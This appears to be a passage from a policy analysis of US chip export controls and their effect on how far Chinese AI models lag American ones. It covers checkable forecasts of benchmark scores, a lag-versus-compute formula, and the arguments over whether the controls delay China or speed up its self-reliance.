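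There is no public count of the H200s delivered, so nobody can tell whether the condition was met. No Chinese site of that size is publicly known, and Horinger has about a ninth of that computing power. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the sales to ease Chinese developers' shortage in the short term, which is consistent with the narrower gap that summer. But K3 came out only seven months after the announcement, and Moonshot reportedly relied on chips abroad, so H200 sales probably contributed little to the model.

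Policy changes make all these forecasts harder to judge, because a forecaster could have been right about how chips affect models but wrong about which chips China would get. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's approach inconsistent.

### Forecasts that can still be checked

In July 2026, scaling01 extrapolated the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores to estimate when one would reach 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The central estimate was 7 March 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave earlier central estimates, both in the last days of December 2026.

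Those dates may be slightly late, because Epoch AI has since raised K3's score to 157.3. That leaves less than four points to gain, which would take a little over three months from K3's release at Moonshot's estimated 13.8 points a year. However, extrapolating from one developer's trend is unreliable, especially when its supply of chips is about to change.

The newest reports on supply suggest the opposite. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. American companies' safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from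 six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

A longer interval between releases raises a developer's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last one was. Until its next release, the developer falls behind by one month every month, so its average lag is three months above its lag at release if it releases a model every six months, and six months above it if it releases one every year. If every leading Chinese developer slowed from six-month to yearly releases, Epoch AI's seven-month average would rise to ten, close to the nine months that Ahmed reported as a possibility. The rise would be smaller if other developers released strong models in between.

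| Forecast | Made | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot reaches an ECI of 161 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai reaches an ECI of 161 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| The Chinese trend reaches an ECI of 161 (scaling01) | July 2026 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | February 2027 |
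| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 (The Business Times) | November 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K4, if it loses computing power abroad (KIberblick) | November 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | Late 2027 |
| Huawei has no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 (McGuire) | December 2025 | Late 2027 |
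| Huawei's output falls to 1 or 2 per cent of Nvidia's (McGuire) | December 2025 | End of 2027 |

scaling01's trends lead to a Chinese overtaking on the Artificial Analysis index but none on the ECI, so the two indexes should give clearly different answers by the end of 2027. The lag formula can't produce a Chinese lead at all while the United States has more compute. A lasting lead on the ECI would mean that one of its assumptions had failed badly.

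### The case that controls take effect late

A chip can easily take one to two years to affect a model, because a company must first buy and install it, run experiments, train the model and test the result. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale under American pressure, according to AI Frontiers, and the lack of it still holds back Huawei's chips in 2026.

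Stockpiles have added to the delay. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock of foreign memory to last into 2026, more than a year after the United States restricted exports of it. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of almost two years, assuming China had no other chips.

Older chips also keep working, so a gap in yearly output changes the gap in total computing power only gradually. Suppose the United States starts with five times China's computing power and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that China adds only a twenty-fifth as much computing power each year as the United States, and that neither country retires any chips.

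| Years from the start | American stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 250 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 625 | 41 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 79 | 20 | 13 |

In this example, cutting China off from foreign chips adds three months to the lag in the first year and six months within three years. The example is harsher than reality because it excludes smuggled and rented chips. It also assumes that training runs grow in proportion to the national chip stock. CSIS instead expects China to postpone the effect by concentrating its chips, but only until around 2030, when it expects a single model to need millions of them. The number of chips in large training runs has grown 1.69-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 100,000 chips in early 2025 would grow to a million by mid-2029, which roughly supports CSIS's date.

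Supporters of the delay argument can explain any year without an effect by saying that the effect is still to come, so the argument needs a date to be testable. If the United States really closes off rented chips and smuggling from early 2027, the lag should be close to ten months in early 2028. A lag still at seven months or less by then would count heavily against the argument.

Even if the lag grew, its cause would be unclear, because American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two campaigns as a simultaneous attack on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Separating their effects will require finding developers that make little use of one of these methods, such as a company that trains on domestic chips but still distils American models.

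### The case that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Opponents argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened, and that chip shortages probably encouraged many of the efficiency techniques Chinese developers published. Companies such as Alibaba have begun to run their models entirely on Chinese hardware.

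The likely mechanism is guaranteed demand, which brings in customers who find the faults in Huawei's chips and software. Epoch AI adds that Chinese developers may be more willing to share details of their models with Huawei than American companies with closed models would be with a chip maker. Huawei could then design its next chips for models that haven't been built yet.

Timing alone is weak evidence, though. Demand for AI chips soared everywhere after 2022, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before that. AI Frontiers reaches the opposite conclusion by considering what would have happened without the controls. With extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. On this account, controls on chips may have increased demand for Huawei's products, but controls on machines reduced its ability to make them by much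 more.

Some of the new demand may also have been wasted. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, and suggests that the controls may have led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons. It calls the evidence for this weak. If the reports are true, counts of installed chips overstate what Chinese developers can use.

Efficiency techniques help the follower less than they seem to, because Chinese developers publish many of them and American companies can then apply them to far more compute. A technique that both sides use raises a for both in the formula, which shortens the lag in months but leaves the compute ratio unchanged.

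The Cold War gives some support to both sides. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through a joint committee, CoCom. American Action Forum concludes that those controls delayed their rivals' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. A supporter of chip controls quoted by The Cipher Brief would also accept controls that fall short of prevention, arguing that they impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI even with today's smuggling.

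Under the formula, a control that halves Chinese developers' compute adds three months to the lag. To recover those months through self-reliance, they would have to double their remaining compute relative to American compute. Better software could provide that doubling. The team that post-trained DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips almost tripled utilisation. Repeating that gain across all Huawei's chips would cut the lag by nearly five months, provided Nvidia's customers made no similar gain.

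Larger gains would have to come from chip production. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is about a seventh of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. If Nvidia's output stayed flat after 2028, the ratio of its yearly output to Huawei's would fall from 25 to about 7 by 2030, and the corresponding lag would fall from 14 months to 9. If Nvidia's output instead grew 2.5-fold a year from 2028 to 2030, the ratio would be above 40, and the lag would be more than 16 months.
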